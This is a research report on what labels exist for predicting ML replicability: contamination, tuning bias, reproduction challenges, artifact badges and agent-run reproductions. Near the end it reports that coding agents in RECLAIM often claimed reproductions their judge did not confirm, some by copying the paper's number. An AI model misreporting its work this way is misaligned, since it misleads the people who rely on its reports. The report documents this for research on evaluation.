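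The solution is to attach a compute range to every claim. "Optimizer A is faster than AdamW" is too vague to label. A testable version might be that A needs at least 20% less data than AdamW to reach the same error, for models of 0.1 to 0.5 billion parameters trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, after 50 tuning trials for each optimizer. A retest at 7 billion parameters would examine a broader claim, so its failure would not count against the original. Where a paper gives no range, labelers could use the range of its experiments and record separately whether the paper implied a wider one.

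### Cues inside and outside the paper

The most direct cue is the number of tuning trials for each method. If a paper also reports how much scores varied across settings, a predictor can calculate the gap that unequal tuning alone would produce and subtract it from the reported gain. In the example with 50 trials against 5, it would subtract 1.1 points.

Few papers have supplied this information. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing. While 74% reported at least some of their best hyperparameters, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range of settings searched. Practice may have improved since then. Where it hasn't, a predictor will be missing data, as it is with error bars.

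The origin of the baseline's score is probably easier to find. Authors may copy it from an earlier paper, run the baseline with its default settings, or tune it themselves. Among the optimizer papers that Wen and colleagues reviewed, the Soap paper was one of the few that tuned AdamW separately. It claimed a 1.4-times speed-up, the closest to the retest's result, while most others claimed 2. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that claims are more reliable when the baseline is tuned separately. A program could also check whether the baselines include older and simpler types of method, as *A Troubling Analysis* recommends.

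To judge whether a gain holds at other model sizes, a predictor could extract the sizes of the smallest and largest models tested and how the gain changes between them. A gain that stays at 5% across three sizes is better evidence of a gain at a fourth size than one that falls from 15% to 5%. If a paper tests only one size, there is no trend to extract, so the predictor should score the claim for that size alone.

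Other papers contain some useful evidence. A program that collected published scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 would have found several of about 64%, far above the 49% in "Spurious Rewards". The scores compared must come from exactly the same test conditions. The commenter on LessWrong first compared the 49% with a score of 55.4% on the full MATH dataset instead of the 500-problem subset. In recommender research, Benigni and colleagues warn that different datasets and ways of splitting them make scores hard to compare across papers.

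Other causes of failure don't appear in the paper. Authors may have tuned their method by hand for months without recording it. The paper that introduced the Sophia optimizer compared it with AdamW at a tuned learning rate, so a predictor would probably have rated the comparison as fair. But Wen and colleagues found that the code did not fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. In their tests on models below 0.5 billion parameters, Sophia gave no significant speed-up. Finding the shuffling problem required reading the code and retraining the models.

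## Can a result reproduce exactly and still be wrong because test data leaked?

Yes, because someone who reruns a paper's code on the same test questions should get about the same score whether the model works out the answers or recalls them from training. If it recalls them, the result has been reproduced, but the claim that the model can solve such problems may be false. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want ML conferences to create a track for critiques. They named it "Refutations and Critiques" rather than "Reproducibility" partly because a result can be reproducible and technically correct while the paper's account of it is misleading.

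### How test questions get into training data

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark test items, or near copies, in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone meaning to cheat, because developers train language models on text crawled from the web, where benchmark authors publish their questions and other people copy them, often with solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to GitHub repositories that hold benchmark problems beside their official solutions. Developers commonly delete training text that shares too many word sequences with a benchmark, but a reworded copy can get through.

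Suppose a model solves a share p of new questions and a share r of leaked ones, and a share c of the test has leaked. Then

score = (1 − c)p + cr

Suppose 25% of a test's questions leaked, and a model answers 90% of those correctly but only 50% of the rest. It scores 60% overall. Anyone who reruns the test will get about 60% again, but the model would score 50% on new questions of the same difficulty.

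Contamination is one form of *data leakage*, which covers any information that reaches a model in training but wouldn't be available when someone uses the model on new cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, surveyed sciences that use machine learning and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting roughly 300 papers. One common mistake is to put records from the same person in both the training set and the test set. In their case study, complex models had seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. They add that nobody could have found those errors by reading the papers, which is a problem for a predictor that uses only a paper's text.

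Psychologists have some protection against this problem because replications use new participants, and an effect that was a fluke of one sample usually won't appear in another. New participants don't expose every error, though. If the procedure lets people guess the hypothesis, the second sample's results may be biased too. A leaked test is an error specific to one sample, so the equivalent protection in machine learning is a new set of test questions.

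### What happened on new test sets

The best-known early attempt to check for leakage, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), looked for a gradual kind. Researchers had tuned models against the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, and each time a team keeps the setting that scores best, its model fits those particular images a little better. Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure to collect 10,000 new images, taking photos from the same website and a similar period and paying workers to label them under the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, but leakage turned out not to be the cause.

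They split the drop into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap comes from tuning on the old images, and the distribution gap from any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Sampling error was only about one point. If tuning were to blame, later models should have lost the most, because their developers had more chances to tune. The fitted line pointed the other way:

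new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each one-point gain on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

So the experiment is not evidence of contamination, but it does show that a *level claim*, which is about a score, can fail while a *ranking claim*, which is about which model or method is better, holds. The best model was 82.9% accurate on the old test but scored 72.2% on the new images. It still beat AlexNet, a much older network, by 28 points, compared with 26 on the old test. Narrow wins were less secure. The models ranked first and fourth on the old test, 0.4 points apart, finished third and first on the new one, both at 72.2%.

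GSM8k, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems, gave a different result. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. They checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models that were older than GSM8k, and so couldn't have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

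Some newer models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to generate the old test's text also tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that memorisation explains part of the gap but not all of it. Models with inflated scores could still be useful. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

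### When contamination changes the winner

If two methods, A and B, start from the same contaminated model, the gap between their scores is

gap = (1 − c)(p_A − p_B) + c(r_A − r_B)

When both methods recall leaked answers equally well, the last term is zero. If a quarter of the test has leaked, a real gain of 4 points shrinks to 3, but A still scores higher, so contamination invalidates the level claim but not the ranking claim.

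The ranking can be wrong if A is merely better at bringing out memorised answers. Suppose the methods are equally good on new questions, half the test has leaked, and A brings out 90% of the leaked answers while B brings out 60%. A will lead by 15 points on every rerun. Comparisons between models from different developers carry a similar risk, because the test may have leaked into only one model's training data. On GSM8k, a contaminated model could outscore a slightly better clean one.

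Contamination therefore damages level claims more often than ranking claims, since any useful leak raises the score. But most papers that propose a method make ranking claims, and a false ranking does more harm because other researchers may adopt the wrong method.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

In the most closely studied example, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Spurious Rewards*). Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1.

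Wu and colleagues reproduced the finding that random rewards raised Qwen's score. To test for memorisation, they gave each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often it completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
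| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The zeros on the two newest benchmarks make it hard to argue that Qwen is just good at guessing how problems end. It seems close to certain that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500.

It is less clear whether the leak explains the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on arithmetic problems generated with random numbers, which no model could have seen. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, showed at most small and unstable gains with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic. But long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and Wu and colleagues also replaced the usual right-or-wrong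 reward with a graded one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination.

Shao and colleagues prefer another explanation, that random rewards made Qwen write code more often. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. Training with random rewards raised that share to about 95%. Even before this training, the answers with code were right more often than the others, and making the model start with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points. Shao and colleagues attribute the shift towards code to clipping, which limits how far one training step can change a word's probability and in practice favours whatever the model already tends to do.

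Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and in their runs Qwen often improved with clipping turned off. They also got gains from random rewards in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's answers, and argue that strong models benefit whether or not the test has leaked. However, they say themselves that this Llama's base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so the experiment can't rule contamination out. (One of the paper's authors works at Alibaba, which makes Qwen.)

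Later evidence also suggests that a leak isn't necessary. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also included instructions for solving a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models showed the same pattern. The prompts contained no question whose answer a model could recall, so random rewards may make an existing skill easier to use. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

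Under all three explanations, a gain on MATH-500 with Qwen is weak evidence that a new reward teaches mathematics, because rewarding answers by coin toss does nearly as well. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that uses the model's own majority answer as the reward. Both worked on Qwen models, so a rerun on Qwen would have confirmed both papers' numbers, but they often gave no gain on other model families.

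The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding a random-reward run as a control, much as a drug trial includes a placebo. Compared with that control, correct rewards added 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points on MATH-500. Prompting the untrained model is a control that takes even less compute. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt alone raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak and colleagues argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least outscore the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

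### An audit that found two faults at once

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports contamination and faulty scoring in a benchmark that most leading developers used. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug description and the code before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see.

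OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for models, but the 82 flawed tasks still make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

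To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details for some tasks. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and could have revealed hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. The audit doesn't estimate how many points exposure added to any model's score.

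The two faults interact. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. A model without this knowledge could write a working fix and still fail the tests. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, a perfect model that had never seen the benchmark would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so small differences near the top could easily reflect exposure to the benchmark rather than skill.

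OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probe found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later audited it too, after the leading models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise may be real progress, but public tasks can leak as soon as they appear, so a contamination check goes out of date with each new model.

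### How well can anyone detect a leak?

| Check | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for overlapping text | The training data | Misses reworded copies |
| Have the model complete a truncated question | The model | Misses recall that isn't word for word |
| Measure how probable the model finds the test text | The model's output probabilities | A familiar style also raises the probability |
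| Change the numbers or wording | The model | May change the difficulty |
| Write a new test | People to write and check it | Expensive, and hard to match in difficulty |

Completion tests need a control because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025 problems word for word, although those problems were too new for it to have seen.

Different checks can also suggest different conclusions about the same model. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which suggests real skill, but the completion test shows heavy memorisation. Both can be true, since a model may have memorised a problem and also be able to solve others like it. A positive completion test therefore shows that the model was exposed to the problems, but only new questions can show how much that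 exposure raised its score.

### What a predictor could read

Dates are the easiest signals to extract. The MATH problems behind MATH-500 came out in 2021 and the Qwen2.5 models in 2024, so the models could have seen those problems in training, but they could not have seen AIME 2025. Comparing dates alone won't separate good papers from bad ones, because most papers test on benchmarks older than their models. Comparing a paper's gains on old and new benchmarks would help more. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 the rewards that ignored correctness changed it by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. With 30 questions in each set, that contrast is only suggestive.

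A program could also record whether the authors checked for contamination and how, whether they tested more than one family of models, and whether they ran a control such as random rewards. It could look up the benchmark and model in earlier audits, which would have flagged Qwen on MATH-500 even if the paper never mentioned contamination. The same evidence of a leak should lower the score of a claim like "model A reaches 80%" more than that of "A beats B" when A and B have the same training data.

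These signals don't occur in psychology papers, so a predictor trained on them would probably give the random-reward result a high score, as it would T-DiffRec. The random-reward result's gain of 21.4 points on 500 questions is about seven standard errors.

Training the predictor on ML results would fix this only if the labels came from new test questions. With labels from reruns, the predictor could even learn to give higher scores to results on old benchmarks, if their well-tested code makes reruns more likely to succeed.

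## What training labels do reproduction challenges and artifact evaluations provide?

Most existing labels for machine learning come from people who reran a paper's code or rebuilt its method on the original data. Organised efforts have produced a few hundred such reports, and conferences have awarded many badges for working code. These records mainly show whether someone could get the experiment to work, and few include evidence on whether the claim would hold with a better baseline, a larger model or a clean test set.

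### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

The largest organised source of training labels is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau launched at the ICLR conference in 2018. Participants choose a recent paper, test some or all of its main claims, and write a report. They may use the authors' code. *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023) reports that most participants have been students who took part through a university course.

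| Edition | Eligible papers | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | Submissions to the conference | 123 papers claimed |
| ICLR 2019 | Submissions to the conference | 90 papers claimed, 26 reports reviewed |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Accepted papers | 173 papers claimed, 84 reports reviewed |
| 2020 | Papers from several top conferences | 23 reports accepted |
| 2021 | Papers from several top conferences | 102 reports submitted |
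| 2022 | Papers from top conferences and journals | 74 reports submitted, 45 accepted |

The journal ReScience C published the accepted reports up to the 2022 edition. Since 2023, a report must first pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal. The challenge held its first in-person conference at Princeton in August 2025. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the next edition will be an official track of the NeurIPS conference in December 2026.

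Some outcomes drop out at every stage. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that teams claimed 173 papers from NeurIPS 2019 but submitted only 84 reports for review. The counts don't show why the other claimed papers have no report. Some students may have run out of time, and others may have given up because the method didn't work, so the data may be missing failed reproductions.

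The papers are also not chosen at random. *Announcing MLRC 2023*, a retrospective by the organisers of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, says that teams tended to choose papers whose experiments run on a single ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Several teams often reported on the same paper, probably because courses assigned it to more than one group. Anyone training a predictor would have to keep these reports in the same data split, to avoid the kind of duplicates that Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found in the psychology data. But duplicate reports are also useful, because disagreement between teams testing the same claim directly measures label noise.

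Peer review then removes more outcomes. The University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge and submitted 30 reports in 2020, of which 9 were accepted. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021) explains that reviewers mainly faulted the rejected reports for covering only a fraction of the original work or offering no new insight. Since 2023 the organisers have discouraged simple reproductions and preferred studies that cover several papers or extend the original claims. That policy is reasonable for a journal, but plain confirmations, which are good training labels, have become harder to publish.

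These filters may bias the success rate in different directions. Teams that choose small papers with working code will succeed more often, while reviewers who want new insights may favour reports of surprising failures. The share of successes among published reports therefore can't be used as a base rate for machine learning, and it's unclear whether it is too high or too low.

The reports also don't contain a simple label. Pineau and colleagues note that some readers want a "reproducibility score", but most findings don't suit such a coarse summary. A report may confirm one claim, fail to confirm a second, and find that a third holds only on the original dataset. Since 2020 the organisers have asked teams to fill in a summary template focused on the paper's central claims. Because the reports share this structure, *Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"* (2023) could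 use scripts to assemble a dataset of 70 reports from the 2020 and 2021 editions. Entries in the ReScience C index link to the report, its code and its review, but have no field for the outcome.

With the 45 reports from 2022, there are about 115 structured documents from which a person or a language model could extract outcomes. If each report tested four claims, they would yield about 460 labels. These would carry less information than labels from 460 separate papers, because claims from one paper share code, authors and evaluators.

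### Twenty-two papers and forty hours each

Two widely quoted success rates come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), for which Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped 8 of the 30 because they could not get the data or hardware. They found both code and data for 7 of the remaining 22 papers but only data for the other 15, so they wrote the code for those themselves. They spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact the original authors.

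They defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset, and called its result identical, consistent (different numbers but the same conclusion) or failed. A paper counted as a success if every experiment they completed was identical or consistent, and as a partial success if some of those failed.

| Outcome | Code and data | Data only |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 1 |
| Partial success | 1 | 4 |
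| Failure | 1 | 5 |
| No result | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 15 |

Counting partial successes, reproduction succeeded for 6 of the 7 papers with code and data (86%) and 5 of the 15 with data only (33%). The 95% confidence intervals, 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%, overlap. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time.

Gundersen and colleagues cite a less encouraging study of eight language-processing papers with open code and data, in which 25% of the reproduction attempts succeeded. The two studies used different criteria, and both samples are so small that the true rate remains very uncertain.

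The definitions matter as much as the sample size. One paper about an optimisation algorithm contained 68 experiments. The team completed about eight, and roughly one agreed with the original, yet the paper counts as a partial success in the 33%. Another paper counts as a full success because the team completed one of its ten experiments and got a consistent result. The team ran out of time on three of the five papers with no result. If all five were treated as missing rather than as failures, the rate for papers with data only would be 50%.

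The study's labels need checking before use, because its paper-by-paper table lists only one full success while its summary counts six. Applying the study's definitions to each paper's percentages gives six, so the summary seems to be right and the table's last column wrong for five papers.

Labeling each experiment separately would provide more labels. The 22 papers contained 345 experiments, and the team completed about 119. But about 70 of those came from two papers, so a predictor trained on them would learn mostly about those two papers.

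The team also recorded 20 types of problem and fitted a model to see which were associated with failure to reproduce. In five papers, the dataset described didn't match the version found online, and none of the five reproduced. Four papers didn't specify random seeds, and all four reproduced, so a predictor trained on these labels would treat missing seeds as a sign that a paper will reproduce. This pattern probably arose because the team recorded missing seeds as a problem with the code, which only papers that had shared code could have. The model classified 91% of the papers correctly, but with 20 inputs, 22 papers and no test set, that figure is almost no evidence of how well it would do on new papers.

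### Repeating human evaluations

Language-processing researchers often ask people to rate a system's output, such as how fluent a summary is. In a series of shared tasks that began as ReproGen in 2021 and later became ReproNLP, research teams have repeated such evaluations and compared the ratings with the published ones. The fifth edition added ratings by language models as a "sanity check", according to *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (2025). The organisers of a linked project, ReproHum, coordinate many laboratories, choosing the evaluations and setting the procedure, whereas teams in the open part of the shared task choose for themselves.

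The organisers call these studies reproductions, but under the definitions used here they are closer to replications, because new people supply new ratings. Their results are therefore the ML labels most like those in psychology, and the number of raters corresponds directly to the number of participants. A social-science predictor would be most likely to work on these claims.

However, each reproduction again gives several results that could serve as the label, rather than a simple yes or no. Suppose the original raters gave systems A and B average scores of 4.2 and 3.8, and new raters give them 3.9 and 3.7. A still wins, but both scores have fallen and the gap has halved, so someone has to decide which of these results to use. The series has probably produced only dozens of outcomes, and they concern human ratings of text, while most ML claims rest on automatic scores.

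An earlier review of reproductions in language processing suggests that published results tend to be lucky. According to Gundersen and colleagues' summary, repeating an experiment under the same conditions gave a worse result than the reported one more often than a better one. If authors reported typical results, worse and better results should be about equally common.

### Artifact evaluation and its badges

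In an artifact evaluation, a committee checks the code and data behind a paper, usually after the conference has accepted it. The process is common at systems conferences such as EuroSys and security conferences such as USENIX Security. Authors decide whether to enter. Committee members, many of them junior researchers, download the material and try to run it by following the instructions. If something breaks, they can usually ask the authors for help through an anonymous message board.

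Authors can earn up to three badges. "Available" means that the material is in a public archive, whether or not anyone has run it. "Functional" means that the material is documented and complete enough to run. "Reproduced" means that the committee used it to obtain the paper's main results. Under the ACM's policy, the committee's numbers can differ from the paper's within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, provided the differences don't change the main claims. Evaluators have to judge what is close enough, so a program that runs 2.0 times as fast as its rival in the paper but 1.8 times as fast on the committee's machine could pass at one conference and fail at another. The badge doesn't record the committee's figure.

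Because conferences publish the badges in a standard form, they are easy to collect and are the most machine-readable labels described here, but they are also the least detailed.

The main ML conferences have mostly relied on checklists and code policies rather than artifact evaluation. At NeurIPS 2019, authors did not have to submit code, and reviewers were not expected to use it to judge the work. Pineau and colleagues report that reviewers said code was available in 5,298 reviews and that they had looked at it in 2,255. Neither figure shows whether the code worked. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* does award badges for shared code, shared data and independent reproductions. It also publishes reproductions of its own papers in a separate track.

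The best-known attempt in systems research to measure a success rate without volunteers is a 2016 study by Collberg and Proebsting, who tried to run the code from 601 papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) gives the success rate as 48.3%, while Gundersen and colleagues give 32%. The figures probably differ because the study used more than one limit on effort. Collberg and Proebsting did not check whether the results matched, so their outcome corresponds to "functional" rather than "reproduced".

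Contact with authors can change the label too. In Raff's reimplementations, 85% of attempts succeeded when the authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply, although authors with sound results may have been more willing to help. In an artifact evaluation, the authors may repair the code before the committee decides. The badge then applies to the repaired version, while a predictor would usually have to score papers with unrepaired code.

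### Few failures, and many blanks

Authors who know their code is fragile can avoid an embarrassing result by not entering a voluntary evaluation, and those who do enter get help with their mistakes. The entrants are therefore likely to include few failures, and a model needs examples of failure to learn to predict it. If 90% of entrants pass, a model can be 90% accurate by predicting that everyone passes.

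Van Calster and colleagues suggest collecting 200 failures to check calibration. That would take about 1,400 reproduction attempts if one in seven failed, as among Gundersen and colleagues' papers with code.

The few failures may also be unusual. Authors who volunteer typically fail because of something they didn't foresee, such as a software library that has changed since they wrote the code. Authors who never managed to rerun their own experiment stay out, so their papers are missing from the training data. Reweighting the entrants, as for covariate shift, works only if the recorded features explain who enters, but entry also depends on whether the authors know their code works, which no feature records.

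Treating every paper without a badge as a failure adds failures to the training set, but most of those labels could be wrong. Suppose a conference accepts 100 papers, 60 enter the artifact evaluation, and 54 earn the "reproduced" badge. Suppose also that 28 of the 40 papers that stay out would have passed. Then 28 of the 46 papers without a badge, or 61%, would be wrongly labeled as failures.

For a paper with features x, the chance of a badge is

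P(badge | x) = P(enters | x) × P(passes | enters, x)

Whether a paper enters artifact evaluation depends on its authors' time, their employer's rules and whether their field expects it. At NeurIPS 2019, for example, authors from industry were less likely than academics to supply code with the first submission. A model trained with missing badges as negative labels could therefore learn to recognise company papers and give them low replicability scores. If every paper were equally likely to enter, and entrants were typical, the missing badges would lower all the scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

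A proposal by Hicsonmez and colleagues would avoid this confusion. Reviewers would compare a paper's experiment logs with its claims and mark them as consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable, with "unavailable" as the default. They would also recompute the reported scores from the model's saved outputs. Five experienced reviewers who tried this recomputation needed about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 to 60 minutes for a longer one. If conferences adopted the scheme, it would produce real negative labels for papers whose authors did not volunteer for a separate evaluation. The labels would still cover only the reported numbers, and a dishonest author could forge the saved outputs.

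### A trend calculated from documentation

Coakley and colleagues studied 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. Nobody reran these papers, so the study does not solve the problem of scale. The estimate combines the papers' descriptions of their code and data with the two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues' 22 papers.

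A language model read the text of each paper and answered questions about it, including whether the experiments used open data and whether the paper linked to code. It did not check whether the links worked or whether the code was complete. Among the 52,328 papers with experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. (That this equals the estimated reproducibility in 2024 is a coincidence.) The estimate for each year is

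0.86 × (share with code and data) + 0.33 × (share with data only)

The formula gives 0.86 × 0.11 + 0.33 × 0.57 = 0.28 for 2014 and 0.86 × 0.64 + 0.33 × 0.27 = 0.64 for 2024. It uses the same two rates, 0.86 and 0.33, for both years, so the whole rise comes from the increase in sharing. If code became harder to run over the decade, perhaps because experiments need more hardware, these estimates would not reflect it.

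The result also depends on how partial successes and private data are treated. Counting only the full successes, 5 of 7 and 1 of 15, gives a rise from 12% to 48%. Coakley and colleagues say that papers with private datasets can be left out of the estimate, but the formula keeps them in the total, which in effect counts them as failures. Removing them gives a rise from about 42% to 70%. The samples are also small, so the figure for 2024 ranges from 35%, using the lower ends of both 95% intervals, to 78%, using the upper ends.

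Coakley and colleagues call the estimate "highly uncertain" and say that they found no better source for the rates. The increase in sharing is much better supported, because they checked the language model's answers against papers that people had annotated. They found no sign that reproducibility checklists sped up the increase. Of 35 trends (seven kinds of documentation at five conferences), only 15 rose faster after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline.

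This dataset supplies inputs for a predictor rather than labels. The answers about code, data splits, hardware and software would be useful features for tens of thousands of papers. The estimated reproducibility would be useless as a label, because a model trained on it would only learn the formula behind the estimate.

### Which failures the labels can reveal

The table compares the labels with five reasons why an ML claim may fail. The entries are inferences from how people produce each label.

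| Label | Code does not run | Seed variance | Weak baseline | Scale | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Available" badge | No | No | No | No | No |
| "Functional" badge | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "Reproduced" badge | Yes | Only if evaluators retrain with new seeds | No | No | No |
| Gundersen and colleagues' outcomes | Yes | A little | No | No | No |
| Challenge reports | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
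| Repeated human evaluations | No | No, but they show variation between raters | No | No | No |

Most of the labels are evidence only about the first problem. A "reproduced" badge may not even mean that seed variance was tested. If the authors supply a trained model or fix the seed in their code, the committee will get nearly the same number however lucky the original run was. Gundersen and colleagues' reimplementations do use new random numbers, but usually in only one attempt, so a failure could come from luck, a bug in the new code or a detail missing from the paper.

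The challenge reports are the main exception. According to the ML Reproducibility Challenge, strong submissions use the authors' code as a starting point for hyperparameter searches, ablations, and tests on other data and models. The searches can expose weak baselines, and the tests on new data can expose contamination. Tests at larger scale are rare because most teams have little hardware.

People who read the code may also notice leakage that the outcome doesn't reveal. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention programs that pretrain on the test data or leave out difficult samples, with no sign of it in the paper. An evaluator can describe this in a report, but a badge can't record it, and the reported number may still reproduce perfectly.

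Anyone who turns the challenge reports into labels should therefore record each check separately, since a single label can't show that a claim passed one check and failed another. The entry for each claim would list the outcome, or "not tested", for rerunning the code, changing the seeds, tuning the baseline, changing the scale and using new test data. T-DiffRec, the recommender that reproduced almost perfectly and then lost to a much older method, would get a success for the rerun and a failure for the tuned baseline.

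## What training labels do coding agents provide?

Coding agents can retest papers far faster than student volunteers. In 19 days in the summer of 2026, people using agents tested claims from 2,226 machine-learning papers, whereas the human challenges have produced a few hundred reports since 2018. An agent reproducing a result is fairly good evidence that the reported number is right. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence against the paper, because agents often run the wrong experiment or stop early.

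### From a paper to a verdict

An *agent-run reproduction* is an attempt by an AI coding agent to rerun or rebuild a paper's experiments and check its claims. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, describe the process for 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. One of their examples is SharpZO, a method for adapting a model that links images and text. An attempt goes roughly like this:

1. A program reads the paper and extracts a claim to test. For SharpZO, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.
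2. The agent fetches the artifacts, meaning whatever code, data and trained weights the authors released.
3. It installs the software and repairs what doesn't work, for example by rebuilding a package for a different processor.
4. It runs the experiment within a fixed compute budget.
5. It compares its number with the paper's. The organisers have set the tolerance in advance.
6. A second language model acts as judge, reading the logs and output files and assigning a verdict.

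The judge matters because agents' reports of their own results are unreliable. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 reproductions and the judge confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but only 10 of its runs passed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and 27 passed. The judge never reruns the experiment, but it traces each number to the run that produced it and can recompute scores from saved outputs. It gives zero to an agent that copied the number from the paper.

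Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's "reproduced" verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and both missed and false reproductions lower the score. Only one person graded each run, so some of the disagreement may be due to human error.

The choice of target limits what a successful replication can show. Salunkhe and colleagues pick the configuration in the paper that needs the least compute and still supports its main claim. SharpZO claims an improvement over baselines, but the target is a single accuracy, 79.42%. An agent can reach it without running any baseline, which would confirm the reported accuracy without testing whether SharpZO outperforms other methods.

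Tolerances also produce false failures. Suppose the tolerance and the standard deviation of scores between seeds are both 1 point. The gap between two runs then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a faithful rerun would fall more than a point short about 24% of the time, even if the reported run was typical.

### The ICML 2026 challenge

The largest collection of agent-run reproductions comes from a challenge that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran with AlphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints. The challenge lasted from 15 July to 2 August, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants chose a paper from the ICML conference, gave it to a coding agent, and published a logbook of the commands, code and results for each claim. An automated judge then checked the logbooks.

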